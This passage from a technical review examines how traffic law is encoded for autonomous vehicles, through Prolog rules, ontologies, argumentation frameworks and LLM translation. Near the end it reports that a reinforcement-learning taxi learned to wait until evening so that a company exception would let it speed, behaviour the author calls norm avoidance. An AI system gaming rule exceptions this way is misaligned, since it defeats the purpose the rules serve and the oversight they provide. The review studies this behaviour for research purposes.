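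The draft describes behaviour, such as predicting hazards and being considerate around pedestrians. It sets no numerical safety target, partly because early deployments will be too small to show whether vehicles meet one. In workshops that the Department for Transport commissioned, people often found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous but could readily describe behaviour that fit it. Such descriptions probably help an examiner more than a programmer, since "considerate" is no easier to check here than in RoTRA's output. The draft also does not require a vehicle to explain its actions, because the department decided to deal with explainability elsewhere.

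The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, still described the Statement as a draft on 27 November, two days after MPs debated the regulation of driverless vehicles. The government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of committee correspondence.

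### Rule 171 from text to verdict

*A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sartor and Wyner, 2025) presents a logic program that covers some of the Code's rules on junctions. The program is designed to run inside the vehicle, where it checks actions that a learned component proposes. It represents "must" and "should" as separate predicates.

Rule 171, the stop-sign rule, applies where a solid white line crosses the road. Drivers have to halt behind this line and then wait for a safe gap. Sartor and Wyner first rewrite the rule in Logical English, a restricted English that a program converts into Prolog. Slightly shortened, their version is:

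- a vehicle must stop behind the line
- if it is at a junction
- and it sees a stop sign
- and it sees a solid white line
- and there is no exception for it.

The Prolog rule has the same structure. In simplified notation, with ":-" for "if" and commas for "and", it is:

```
must(V, stop_behind_line) :-
    at(V, junction),
    sees(V, stop_sign),
    sees(V, solid_line),
    not(exception(V)).
```

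Suppose a vehicle is at such a junction and intends to drive straight on. Its sensors supply the three facts, the program finds no exception, and it derives the duty to stop. It also logs the situation, the query and the result. In plain English, the verdict would be that the vehicle must stop because it is at a junction, it detects a stop sign and a solid white line, and no exception is known. A police officer could check each reason against a camera recording without reading any Prolog.

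The explanation covers only what somebody has encoded. The Prolog rule leaves out the wait for a safe gap, which is the harder half of rule 171. It also has no condition that ends the duty to stop, so under the rule a vehicle that has stopped properly must still stop for as long as it sees the sign and the line. The German formula for stop signs avoids this with a clock. In rule 170, Sartor and Wyner drop the condition that the vehicle is turning, so under their version a vehicle going straight on should also give way to a pedestrian at the kerb. Anyone who compares the Logical English with the original can find such gaps, which seems to be the main benefit of the intermediate step.

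### Good reasons for breaking a rule

Sartor and Wyner want their vehicle to be able to break rules for good reasons. Their examples include moving past a red light to make room for an emergency vehicle, mounting the pavement, and rushing a patient to hospital. Nobody can list all such reasons in advance, so the program contains an open-ended exception. Emergency vehicles are always exempt, and any other vehicle is exempt if its program contains a justification, which the rule does not restrict.

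As written, the rule lets any reason cancel the duty to stop. The duty lapses whether a designer adds the fact that the vehicle is taking a patient to hospital or that the passenger is late for work. Sartor and Wyner acknowledge that they have not yet formally defined how a vehicle's justification relates to a particular action.

Sartor and Wyner leave the judgement to a second program, the validator, which they compare to a police officer or a judge. When a roadside camera reports a violation, the vehicle sends the validator its type, its view of the surroundings and its reasoning. The validator imposes a penalty or accepts mitigating circumstances. But because it has the same rules as the vehicle, if it also accepts the vehicle's stated reason as a fact, it will find the same exception and excuse every vehicle that gives a reason. The published rules contain no test of whether a reason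 is good enough. Sartor and Wyner call their approach a proof of concept, and the part on violations was still unfinished.

The exception also removes the violation, because once it applies, the program no longer derives the duty to stop. The encoding therefore treats a vehicle that ran the stop sign for a good reason the same as an ambulance that never had the duty, although Sartor and Wyner distinguish the two cases in their text.

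A separate piece of code covers vehicles that have a duty and consider breaking it. Each vehicle starts with a number of tokens, similar to points on a driving licence. It can break a rule if it has enough tokens to pay the penalty, and doing so makes it less willing to break rules in future. If it has T tokens and a willingness B, and the penalty is P, its new willingness is

B − (P/T)·B = B·(T − P)/T.

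A vehicle that starts with 12 tokens and a willingness of 0.4 has 9 tokens and a willingness of 0.3 after a penalty of 3. A second offence of the same kind leaves it with 6 tokens and a willingness of 0.2. Its willingness falls in proportion to its tokens, whatever its reasons were. Sartor and Wyner intend the vehicle to examine its reasons at this point as well, but the published code only checks whether it has enough tokens for the penalty. A vehicle with a clean record could therefore drive through a stop sign for no reason.

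The one safeguard is that if the vehicle sees a road user it might hit, it follows the rules that would prevent the collision. If it sees nobody, it may speed or fail to stop at a junction. This protection is weak because stop signs often stand where drivers can't see who is coming.

### Passengers who want a lawful vehicle

Passengers may also give a vehicle reasons to break the law. In an online survey for *Law and Order*, Stampf, Knuth and colleagues showed 49 German participants videos of an autonomous vehicle that obeyed the law to its passenger's disadvantage. It drove past the passenger's friend, who was waiting in a no-stopping zone, kept to 60 km/h while other vehicles overtook it, and kept its distance while others pushed into the gap.

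| Number of participants, out of 49 | No-stopping zone | Speed limit | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the vehicle to behave differently | 17 | 10 | 12 |
| Would behave differently if they were driving | 37 | 32 | 35 |

Nearly all of these people meant they would break the rule, although a few would have left an even larger gap. At least half of the participants also said they would take control from the vehicle, and about three quarters said so for the no-stopping zone. So most people wanted the vehicle to obey the law, but many of them would have overridden it when it did. Stampf and colleagues suggest that users want to keep responsibility for such violations.

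They then put 30 people, with an average age of 24, into a virtual-reality simulator. Each had to pick up a man standing in a no-stopping zone. They could stop there illegally or drive on to a parking area and wait about a minute for him to catch up. The researchers compared five arrangements, each with 60 drives:

| Arrangement | Illegal stops |
|---|---|
| Manual driving | 52 |
| Manual driving with a warning | 47 |
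| Vehicle objects, then offers to hand over control | 41 |
| Vehicle objects, then stops if the user confirms | 46 |
| Vehicle refuses | 0 |

The vehicle's objection or warning changed somebody's mind in only 14 drives, so asking the passenger to confirm is not much of a safeguard, at least for small offences. Refusing seems to do little harm, since people reported similar levels of conflict and trust whether the vehicle refused or gave in. But the real fine for this offence is only 20 to 35 euros, and nobody in the simulator had to pay it. People might be less willing to override a vehicle that stops at a red light.

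### Translation by language models

Analysing hundreds of rules by hand is slow, so some researchers use language models instead. TR2MTL, a 2024 system, uses a language model with step-by-step reasoning to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic, and a person checks the result. Zin and colleagues describe its accuracy on a curated set of rules as strong.

Their own study, from September 2026, removes the person and translates into Prolog. The 20 test rules come from German court decisions on the solid white line, in English translation. A single prompt takes the model, GPT-4.1, through four stages:

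1. It identifies who acts, what they do and how, under what conditions, and whether the rule is a duty, a ban or a permission. It also lists exceptions and unstated background facts.
2. It describes the traffic scene in ordinary language.
3. It writes the Prolog rule and a short explanation of how the rule relates to the text.
4. It puts all of this into a standard format.

One of the rules forbids drivers from using the oncoming lane to overtake on a road with a solid white line. The model identifies overtaking as the action and use of the oncoming lane as the method, then describes a driver stuck behind a slower vehicle. Its Prolog rule bans overtaking if both vehicles are in the same lane, a solid white line separates that lane from an oncoming one, and the driver would use the oncoming lane. It correctly doesn't ban overtaking within the lane, which another of the 20 rules allows.

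Zin and colleagues compared this method with two simpler prompts, each containing 19 worked examples:

| Method | Correct rules, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Four stages | 15 (75%) |
| Direct translation of the original wording | 12 (60%) |
| Translation from a controlled English version | 11 (55%) |

These differences could be due to chance. The four-stage prompt succeeded on four rules that the direct translation got wrong, and failed on one that the direct translation got right. The low score for controlled English is not evidence against Sartor and Wyner's method, because they use a conventional program for that step instead of a language model. Current models are also much more capable than GPT-4.1 and probably make fewer mistakes.

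The kinds of error are more useful to know about than the percentages:

- The direct translation confused "and" with "or". A lane for traffic going straight on or turning left became a lane for traffic doing both.
- One rule forbids drivers to begin overtaking if the lane is so narrow that they would have to cross the line. All three methods missed the connection between the narrow lane and the ban.
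- Rules such as "stop until the light turns green" tended to become bans with no end, because Prolog has no built-in operators for time.
- The model wrote predicates such as "safe distance" without defining them.
- It often included exceptions introduced by "unless", but it did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules prevails.

All three methods also failed on two rules that are hard to express as duties, bans or permissions. Under the first, crossing the line does not in itself violate the separate ban on overtaking. Under the second, a pedestrian crossing such a road may trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane.

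### What a lawyer can check

Most of the four-stage output is in ordinary language, so a lawyer can review it. The background facts need the closest attention. For the overtaking rule, the model inferred that a solid white line separates opposing flows of traffic. That is true of a centre line, but several other rules concern the line at the edge of the road, which drivers may sometimes cross. The model's explanation of its code is weaker evidence that the code is correct, since a model can explain a rule correctly and still encode it wrongly. A lawyer can test the code without reading it by running it on cases whose outcome is known. The two cases in the fog-light table would have exposed the errors there.

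Sasdelli, Steffes and colleagues (2025), in *A Normal Form for Representing Legal Norms*, propose a common format for lawyers and engineers, with examples from German traffic law. They describe a norm by the conditions under which somebody violates it, and sort these into four groups:

V ⇐ O ∧ R ∧ S ∧ T

V stands for a violation, O for the kind of action, R for the place, S for the person and T for the time. For a speed limit of 30 km/h on a certain road, O is driving faster than 30 km/h and R is being on that road, while S and T are always true if the limit applies to everyone at all times. The lawyers start with the headings O, R, S and T, then work out with the engineers what a vehicle would have to detect for each.

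A normative diagram is a graph with the four groups as its axes. Each norm is a region, red for a ban and yellow for a permission, and each concrete case is a point. A point in a red region is a violation unless it is also in a yellow region that marks an exception.

In Sasdelli and colleagues' main example, an object blocks part of a road, and an autonomous vehicle could get past by crossing a solid white line. The German traffic code forbids this, so a program based on the text alone would make the vehicle wait. But German courts have added an exception that lets drivers cross the line to pass an obstacle or a stationary vehicle. The exception does not cover a vehicle that has stopped because of traffic, since passing it counts as overtaking. The diagram shows the exception as a yellow rectangle inside the red region. A lawyer who knows the case law would notice if the rectangle were missing,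 but someone comparing the program with the statute would find nothing wrong.

The diagrams are better at showing how norms relate than at showing whether an engineer has classified a manoeuvre correctly. Overtaking and turning left have no natural order, so their positions on the action axis are arbitrary. The format also cannot represent the advice that the Highway Code expresses with "should", so an engineer has to either draw it in red, which turns it into a duty, or leave it out.

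Some of the conditions also need numbers, and the courts have supplied only some of these. Drivers in Germany usually have to leave about 1 m when they pass an obstacle. They have to leave more if somebody might open a car door, and perhaps 2 m beside a bus, but 50 cm may be enough on a very narrow road. Sasdelli and colleagues point out that these figures are guidelines for situations that judges or legal scholars have already considered, while a vehicle needs a distance for every situation it meets.

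## A German pedestrian crossing: tracing behaviour back to expectations

Most of the projects described so far began with the text of a law. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) begins with what stakeholders need and treats the law as one record of those needs. In its example, an autonomous vehicle approaches a zebra crossing at a T-junction where a pedestrian wants to cross. The passenger might want the vehicle to stop only if a collision is imminent, while the pedestrian might want it to slow down early.

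Whatever the engineers choose, they must make assumptions about other people, for instance that an adult will let the car pass first but a child may not. The researchers, most of them at the Technical University of Braunschweig, want engineers to write these assumptions down. If the vehicle later behaves badly, someone can trace the behaviour back to the assumption and the need behind it. Engineers call this traceability, and the Braunschweig method for achieving it is the Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis.

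### Norm behaviour and target behaviour

Norm behaviour is what a road user ought to do across scenarios, given legal, societal and ethical needs. It consists of stakeholder needs, some of which may conflict. Target behaviour is what a road user ought to do in one particular scenario, after somebody has interpreted those needs and resolved the conflicts, so it consists of stakeholder requirements.

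*Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (Salem, Haber and colleagues, 2022), which presents an early version of the method in German, uses a solid white line as an example. The norm is that drivers don't cross it. If something blocks the vehicle's lane and the next lane is free, the designers may decide that the vehicle should cross the line, and cite the German provision on necessity as their reason. A court may have to judge that reason afterwards, so the designers need a record of it.

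### The steps of the method

1. Choose the knowledge sources, which are the documents that express the needs, and analyse them.
2. Describe the relevant things and relations in ontologies, and add rules that infer which manoeuvres comply.
3. Check with a program whether the result is consistent, and with experts whether it is right.

The next step after a failed check depends on the kind of error. Loop A repairs rules that contradict each other or lack detail. Loop B corrects the ontology, usually because a concept is missing. Loop C returns to the sources when the rules seem complete and consistent but experts still doubt that the behaviour is what people want.

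For the crossing, Salem and colleagues use two sources, section 26 of the German traffic code and the administrative guideline on it. They analyse them in the four-part form of a German legal opinion:

- **Premise:** Which duties does section 26 impose on the driver here?
- **Definition:** Drivers have to let pedestrians cross if they recognisably want to use the crossing. White stripes on the road mark a crossing, and a blue sign points it out.
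- **Subsumption:** The stripes and the sign are there, so this is a crossing. The pedestrian is near it, and the authors assume that a person near a crossing intends to cross.
- **Result:** The driver has to approach at moderate speed and stop if necessary.

The third part introduces the assumption about the pedestrian's intention. Section 26 doesn't explain how a driver recognises that someone wants to cross. The 2024 paper also translates the German "erkennbar" (recognisably) as "foreseeably", which would require the driver to predict the intention rather than see it.

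### An ontology of the crossing

Like the Queensland researchers, Salem and colleagues describe traffic in ontologies. They write theirs in a description logic, one of a family of logics for stating which class a thing belongs to and how it relates to other things, so that a program can reason with the statements. In plain English, some of the statements from the two papers are:

- A lane is part of a road.
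- A pedestrian crossing consists of white stripes and a blue sign.
- This pedestrian is in the zone beside the crossing.

The first two define the vocabulary, and the third describes one scene. A program called a reasoner combines all three and draws conclusions. Unless someone has supplied a rule for it, the reasoner can't infer that a vehicle in a lane is also on the road.

One ontology describes the surroundings, such as lanes, signs and road users. A second contains the possible manoeuvres, the facts that call for them and the legal source for each. A grid of 12 zones around the vehicle connects the two ontologies. It has three columns (left, straight on and right) and four rows (two ahead of the vehicle, one level with it and one behind). The rules locate everything by zone rather than by distance in metres.

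A manoeuvre combines a lengthwise part (start, stop, follow the desired speed or follow the vehicle ahead) with a sideways part (keep the lane, change lanes or pass). Slowing down is not among these options, so the rules can't express the pedestrian's wish for the vehicle to slow down early, or the "moderate speed" in the legal result, unless someone lowers the desired speed.

### Four rules

Salem and colleagues print four rules for the crossing. Reworded, they are:

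1. If there are white stripes in the second zone ahead, the vehicle has detected them.
2. If the vehicle has detected the stripes and the blue sign and is near the crossing, there is a valid crossing.
3. If there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian is near it, the pedestrian intends to cross.
4. If a pedestrian intends to cross, the vehicle keeps its lane and stops.

Rule 3 states the assumption about intention openly, but Rule 2 contains another that is easier to miss. Under the paper's interpretation of the guideline, only the stripes are obligatory, but Rule 2 also requires the blue sign. If a lorry has knocked the sign over, the reasoner can't infer that there is a crossing, so it can't infer a duty to stop.

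The authors found that lawyers could discuss these rules most easily as a graph, with arrows leading from the stripes and sign to the valid crossing, then to the pedestrian's intention, and finally to the stop. A lawyer who disagrees with one inference can point to its arrow.

### Two pedestrians

In scenario A, the pedestrian walks straight onto the crossing, and the reasoner infers that stopping is the only manoeuvre that complies. In scenario B, the pedestrian steps onto the road a little earlier, between the vehicle and the crossing. The zone where the pedestrian stands is not beside the crossing, so rule 3 doesn't apply. The vehicle keeps its speed and hits the pedestrian.

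The specification was consistent throughout. A reasoner can detect contradictions. For example, it would report an error if the rules required the vehicle both to stop and to keep its speed, and the ontology stated that these exclude each other. But it can't detect that the rules omit a case nobody has thought of. In scenario B, people found the fault by comparing the inferred manoeuvre with what the vehicle should have done.

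The fault also arose at an awkward point for the method, when the written legal analysis was turned into formal rules. The analysis correctly counts the pedestrians in both scenarios as near the crossing and concludes that the driver has to stop for either of them. "Near" became narrower only when someone turned it into a zone, and the analysis gives no reason for the narrower reading.

The reasoning has a second gap, which is that none of the four rules implies that the vehicle may keep its speed. In the ont
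ology language, a statement that can't be derived is treated as unknown rather than false, so the reasoner's failure to infer that the pedestrian wants to cross is no evidence that the pedestrian doesn't. Driving on seems to be the default when no rule requires a stop. This is weak permission again, with the same risk that a missing rule could make the road appear clear.

### The price of the repair

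Salem and colleagues repair rule 3 by dropping the location, so that any pedestrian in the scene counts as intending to cross. They cite German court decisions that allowed pedestrians, in some cases, to cross without keeping to the stripes. But the vehicle now stops for everyone who stands on the pavement close to a crossing. The table adds two people who don't want to cross, which the paper does not test:

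| Pedestrian | First rules | Repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| At the crossing, wants to cross (scenario A) | stops | stops |
| At the crossing, waiting for a friend | stops needlessly | stops needlessly |
| Before the crossing, wants to cross (scenario B) | drives on, collision | stops |
| Before the crossing, waiting for a friend | drives on | stops needlessly |

The definition of "intends to cross" thus settles the conflict between passenger and pedestrian. The second definition protects more pedestrians than the first but makes the passenger stop more often. That is surely the right direction after a collision. But the passenger's wish appears in neither source, so tracing the rule back won't show that anyone weighed it. The paper suggests adding the pedestrian's posture next, which might spare the passenger some needless stops.

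The repaired rules also do not specify where the vehicle stops. According to the legal analysis, it stops at the crossing. In scenario B, the pedestrian is walking across the road at a point the vehicle reaches before the crossing, so the vehicle would drive through the pedestrian's path before stopping.

In 2022, Salem and colleagues tried a different second scenario, in which a parked car hides the spot where the pedestrian is waiting. The rules did not cover this case either, because the ontology had no concept of a hidden area. They concluded that experts still have to check every scenario and that a program can find only the logical errors.

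### Nine requirements

Salem and colleagues had drawn up nine requirements for such a specification from the earlier literature, and they judged their own method against them:

| The specification should ... | Their verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. come explicitly from stakeholders' needs | met |
| 2. adapt when needs or technical limits change | not assessed |
| 3. be consistent in all the scenarios considered | met |
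| 4. use a consistent description of the surroundings | met |
| 5. include only those details of a scenario that affect the required behaviour | met |
| 6. help to identify the abilities the vehicle needs | not covered |
| 7. leave the technical solution open | met |
| 8. provide criteria for assessing several manoeuvres | only qualitatively |
| 9. work at several levels of detail | only at the most abstract level |

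The first verdict is generous, because the example derives its rules from only one section of the traffic code, and the authors say that a purely legal analysis leaves out relevant needs. They propose the German ethics commission's recommendations as a further source. Adding these would test the method better, because the sources might then conflict.

They also acknowledge limits of scale. An engineer enters each scene by hand, and the reasoner can't detect mistakes in the entry. It also produces redundant conclusions that someone has to sort out. Two scenarios show little about whether the rules would work for a whole city, and no catalogue of scenarios can cover everything that happens on a road. The repair already points to this difficulty, since a rule written for one scenario was wrong when the pedestrian stood a few steps away.

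### What ISO 21448 asks

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that can arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken. Its goal is the absence of unreasonable risk from an insufficient specification of what the vehicle is meant to do, or from insufficient specification or performance of its electrical and electronic parts. The standard gives guidance on design, testing and what to do once the vehicle is in operation.

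Scenario B belongs to the first kind. The cameras, computer and brakes may all work perfectly, and the vehicle still hits the pedestrian because the specification is inadequate. Developers have to look for such insufficiencies and for the conditions that trigger them. In Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, there is a worked case, a hypothetical one, in which a pedestrian steps out between two parked cars:

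- **Hazardous behaviour:** The vehicle follows its lane too fast to brake in time.
- **Insufficiency:** Nobody specified that the surroundings contain hidden areas where people may be.
- **Triggering condition:** There is a pedestrian in such an area.
- **Remedy:** Engineers add hidden areas to the vehicle's model of the world and require it to respond to road users it can't yet see.

If the vehicle uses machine learning to perceive and decide, the same analysis shows that the training data must include scenes with labelled hidden areas. A traced specification therefore also helps engineers decide what data a learned system needs.

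ISO 21448 doesn't explain how to write the specification, and the Braunschweig researchers have given conflicting accounts of what it requires. The 2024 paper states that the standard explicitly requires traceability. A few months later, Nolte and Maurer, who co-wrote that paper, reported in *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025) that the standard only calls traceability "desirable" and makes no specific requirements. They also found that it never explicitly mentions stakeholder needs, although it calls for developers to define how much risk is acceptable, which they think can't be done properly without analysing those needs. In October 2025, ISO marked the standard for revision.

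### Do formulas hide assumptions?

Salem and colleagues criticise researchers, including Rizaldi, Maierhofer and their co-authors, who translate the German traffic code directly into temporal or higher-order logic. They note that some German legal scholars question whether such formalisations are valid. They also argue that lawmakers often choose vague words on purpose, and that a translator who replaces these with exact expressions makes assumptions the formula doesn't record. For example, a reader of a formula that requires a car to stand still for three seconds can't tell why the translator chose three or which situations they had in mind. Salem and colleagues make a similar point about rulebooks, which rank rules by priority, because someone has to decide on the ranking.

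The translators can reasonably reply that nothing prevents them from keeping notes, and Maierhofer and colleagues did so in their plain-language versions of the rules and their lists of thresholds. Salem and colleagues accept that this work links each formula to its legal source, and say it lacks only the assumptions that depend on the scenario. They also argue that the lack of traceability makes it hard to show compliance with ISO 21448, but this argument is much weaker if traceability is merely desirable under the standard.

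Testing an exact formula on recordings of real traffic, as Maierhofer and colleagues did, can also expose an assumption. A rule that says "near" can't fail such a test until someone specifies a distance. Temporal logic can also express when a duty ends. Rule 4 requires the vehicle to stop, but none of the four rules specifies when it may go again. A formula with "until" can do so. In 2022 the Braunschweig group considered the limited expressive power of its logic an advantage, because people can follow the rules more easily. The 2024 paper suggests adding temporal logic for more detailed scenarios.

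Recording assumptions seems more valuable than the ontology, and it would work with any logic. Here, once people had noticed the collision, they could use the record to see which rule to change. But people can only record assumptions they know they are making, and apparently nobody realised that going from "near" to a zone was an assumption.

### Whose expectations count: Waymo's account

A record of needs doesn't settle which needs deserve to be met. Researchers from the robotaxi company Waymo and three American universities take up this question in Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*. They distinguish three kinds of expectation:

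- **Empirical expectations** concern what people will do. Everyone expects some drivers to speed.
- **Normative expectations** concern what people ought to do. Drivers ought to keep to a safe speed.
- **Furtherance expectations** concern what people could do to improve traffic. After a minor collision on a motorway, both drivers could leave at the next exit instead of stopping on the hard shoulder, where others might run into them.

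Good driving, which the paper calls Drivership, means meeting the normative expectations that a society shares, as far as this is feasible. Braking from 60 mph (97 km/h) is the paper's example of feasibility. An average car needs 132 feet (40 m) to stop, and the record cited is 86 feet (26 m), so nobody can reasonably expect a car to stop within 75 feet. It is feasible to expect a car to stop within 125 feet, while stopping within 175 feet would be less than people think a driver owes them.

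Fraade-Blanar and colleagues also separate behaviour that directly affects the chance of injury from behaviour that is merely considerate. Good driving in their sense must be safe, but it can be discourteous. At the crossing, stopping for someone who has stepped onto the road directly affects the chance of injury. Slowing down early so that a pedestrian who is in no danger feels comfortable is probably just considerate.

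They propose comparing the vehicle with reference models, which are mathematical models of how a driver should behave, instead of writing rules. One of these, NIEON, represents the reactions of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the conflict. Another measures how much a vehicle's behaviour surprises the people around it. NIEON would probably have exposed the fault in scenario B, because an attentive driver brakes for a person on the road whatever zone that person came from. But it models the response to a conflict, so unlike a rule about crossings, it can't settle whether a car should stop for somebody who is still standing on the pavement.

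Fraade-Blanar and colleagues argue that matching human drivers' compliance with traffic law would be too lenient a benchmark, because people break the rules so often. They also reject requiring a perfect record, which would ignore emergencies and instructions from police officers. They suggest combining tests in set scenarios with monitoring on the road, and keeping certain events below an acceptably low rate, though they don't propose a figure. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* (2025) describes their paper as a first formal framing of the concept.

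Their definition works best where most people already agree, and they concede that no settled norm exists for hands-free phone calls at the wheel. They hope that studying Drivership will reveal conflicts between stakeholders and guide how these are resolved, but they give no procedure for it. They do offer an argument about fairness. Most people are drivers or passengers at some times and pedestrians at others, so people should look for rules they could accept in any of these roles. A passenger who dislikes stopping may soon have to cross the road on foot, which is a reason to accept some needless stops at crossings. But this argument doesn't determine how close to the kerb a person has to stand before the car stops.

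## A taxi with several stakeholders: arguments and scored reasons

An autonomous vehicle can follow only one course of action, even if its passenger, the police and a cyclist all want something different. Neither the Braunschweig method nor Waymo's account of good driving offers a procedure for settling such conflicts. Researchers in Luxembourg, Norway and China have proposed a procedure that turns the stakeholders' rules into arguments and works out which arguments withstand objections. Researchers at Delft University of Technology instead score each possible manoeuvre from every stakeholder's point of view and add up the scores.

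### Arguments that attack each other

Jiminy is a design for a program that gives moral advice to a machine, named after the cricket who serves as Pinocchio's conscience. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, introduced it with the example of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The home can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. Each stakeholder has an "avatar", a stored set of norms that stands in for the stakeholder when there is no time to ask. The avatars and the sensors supply five arguments:

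1. Parents: the home should alert the parents and leave out the police.
2. Manufacturer: the home should not report its customers to the police unless the law requires it.
3. Law: the home should alert the police, because a minor is doing something illegal.
4. Child: smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal.
5. Sensors: the child is smoking for recreation.

Argument 5 attacks 4, and 4 attacks 3. Argument 3 attacks both 1 and 2, and they both attack it back. In abstract argumentation, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, a program uses only these attacks and not the content of the arguments. It searches for sets of arguments that don't attack each other and that counterattack any outside argument that attacks one of them. Nothing attacks 5, so the program accepts it and rejects 4. The attacks don't settle the choice between the remaining arguments, because one can consistently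 accept 3 and call the police, or accept 1 and 2 and not call them.

To break it, the paper takes as given a ranking of the values behind the norms, with legality at the top and health at the bottom. Someone also has to choose how to compare two sets of values. Under the paper's "democratic" principle, calling the police wins because legality ranks above every value on the other side. Under its "elitist" principle, which in effect compares the lowest value on each side, the result is a tie because both sides appeal to health.

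In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) reject both majority votes and always putting the law first. Their program starts with the attacks between arguments. If these don't settle the matter, it combines norms from different stakeholders. In the smart home, for example, it could combine the manufacturer's exception for legal requirements with the legal duty to alert the police, and the manufacturer's objection would disappear. If this fails too, the program applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the given context. An extended abstract of the paper describes this last step as deciding which stakeholders are the most competent for the dilemma. Liao, Pardo and colleagues again assume that somebody has supplied the rules, so disagreements that the first two steps can't settle are still decided by a ranking from outside the argument.

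### A taxi stopped on the road

Alcaraz's doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), adapts Jiminy to a driverless taxi that learns by trial and error. Jiminy recommends actions in advance and can't learn from their consequences. Alcaraz's program instead evaluates the situation an action has led to, and the taxi learns from that evaluation.

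In the worked example, the taxi has stopped on a city road beside an almost empty car park. Two norms apply: speeding is forbidden, and so is stopping while on the road. The taxi company and law enforcement each have an avatar with rules that turn facts into arguments:

| Stakeholder | If this is true ... | ... the avatar puts forward |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi company | the vehicle is a taxi | "taxi" |
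| | it is not in service | "off duty" |
| | it can't reach the destination in time | "customer late" |
| | there are very few cars on the road | "no traffic" |
| Law enforcement | a car park within 40 m has at least 10 free spaces | "parking near" |
| | the vehicle is in a city | "no exceptions in cities" |
| | it is overtaking | "overtaking" |
| | it is at least 30 km/h over the limit | "far too fast" |
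| | it is on a motorway | "high-speed road" |

Both avatars also contain the two bans, which count as arguments themselves. These are the attacks that concern the ban on stopping:

- "Taxi" attacks the ban, because taxis need to let customers in and out.
- "Off duty" attacks "taxi". The company thus limits its own exception.
- "Parking near" attacks "taxi".
- "High-speed road" attacks "taxi".

The program keeps only the arguments whose facts hold, which here are the ban, "taxi" and "parking near". It then computes the grounded extension, the set one gets by accepting every argument that nothing attacks and working outwards from there:

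1. Nothing attacks "parking near", so it survives.
2. "Parking near" attacks "taxi", so "taxi" falls.
3. Only "taxi" attacks the ban, so the ban survives.

The taxi is standing on the road while the ban is in force, so the program returns −1 for a violation. The ban on speeding is also in force, because "no exceptions in cities" defeats "no traffic". The taxi isn't moving, so it obeys this ban and the program returns 0.

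The same rules give these verdicts if the circumstances change:

| Taxi stopped on the road | Surviving arguments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| in service, car park near | "parking near", ban | violation |
| in service, no car park near | "taxi" | no violation |
| off duty, no car park near | "off duty", ban | violation |
| in service, on a motorway, no car park near | "high-speed road", ban | violation |

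The Queensland encoding works in much the same way, with exceptions that defeat a ban and conditions that defeat the exceptions. Argumentation adds a record of whose rule decided the case. But the thresholds are as arbitrary as before, since the taxi would have committed no violation if there had been nine free spaces instead of ten.

The calculation also doesn't check whether an attack is justified. Suppose the company adds the argument that the car park charges a fee, as an attack on "parking near". "Taxi" then survives, and the stop is no longer a violation. Law enforcement could respond with an attack of its own. The verdict therefore depends on who may add arguments and until when.

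If "taxi" and "parking near" attacked each other, the grounded extension would contain neither, and the status of the ban would be undecided. In such cases, the program uses a fixed ranking of the stakeholders. If law enforcement ranks above the company, the program deletes the company's attack and the ban holds. If the ranking doesn't settle the question, the program treats the ban as not in force.

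### What the taxi learns

None of these arguments reach the part of the taxi that learns. After each action, it receives a reward for doing its job and, separately, the sum of the violation signals, which in the example is −1. Over many trials it learns to predict both numbers for every action. It then chooses in strict order of priority, first keeping the actions with the fewest expected violations and then taking the one with the highest expected reward. In another of Alcaraz's examples, a customer is waiting at the roadside, the limit is 50 km/h and there is a parking spot nearby:

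| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives on to the parking spot at 50 km/h. Like Makarova and Abbas, Alcaraz keeps the norms separate from the reward, so that a high reward can't outweigh a violation.

Alcaraz tested the design on a grid of 100 squares with roads, pavements and walls. The simulated taxi had to collect a passenger and take them to a building. It could pick the passenger up on the road or, for a small penalty, at a parking spot. After two million learning steps, it avoided violations and earned 77 of the 79 points possible without them. In a version with no penalty for time without a passenger, it earned the maximum of 140.5 points, again without a violation.

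But it reached the maximum in a way nobody intended. The company's rules lift the ban on speeding when a passenger is late, and they count any passenger in the evening as late. The taxi therefore learned to wait until evening, when it could drive fast, instead of hurrying to its passenger. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and devotes a later chapter to countermeasures. Counting violations can't reveal it, because the ban was not in force when the taxi drove fast.

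In another test, the program reimposed the speed limit at random to imitate a human operator, and the taxi learned to comply. Alcaraz also tried a more tolerant version that accepts one expected violation. With this version, the taxi took a short cut across the pavement and earned more.

The tests are good evidence that a simple learning system can follow the verdicts, but they hardly test how the program handles disagreement. All the attacks in the grid go in one direction, so no stalemate can arise and the ranking of stakeholders never matters. Alcaraz also wrote the rules on both sides rather than taking them from a real taxi company or police force.

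### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

The Delft researchers began by asking experts what a vehicle should take into account. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), they contacted 35 experts, and 18 took part, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. In online interviews, the experts worked through a questionnaire at their own pace while a researcher mostly listened. The researchers then coded the answers independently and discussed their differences until they agreed.

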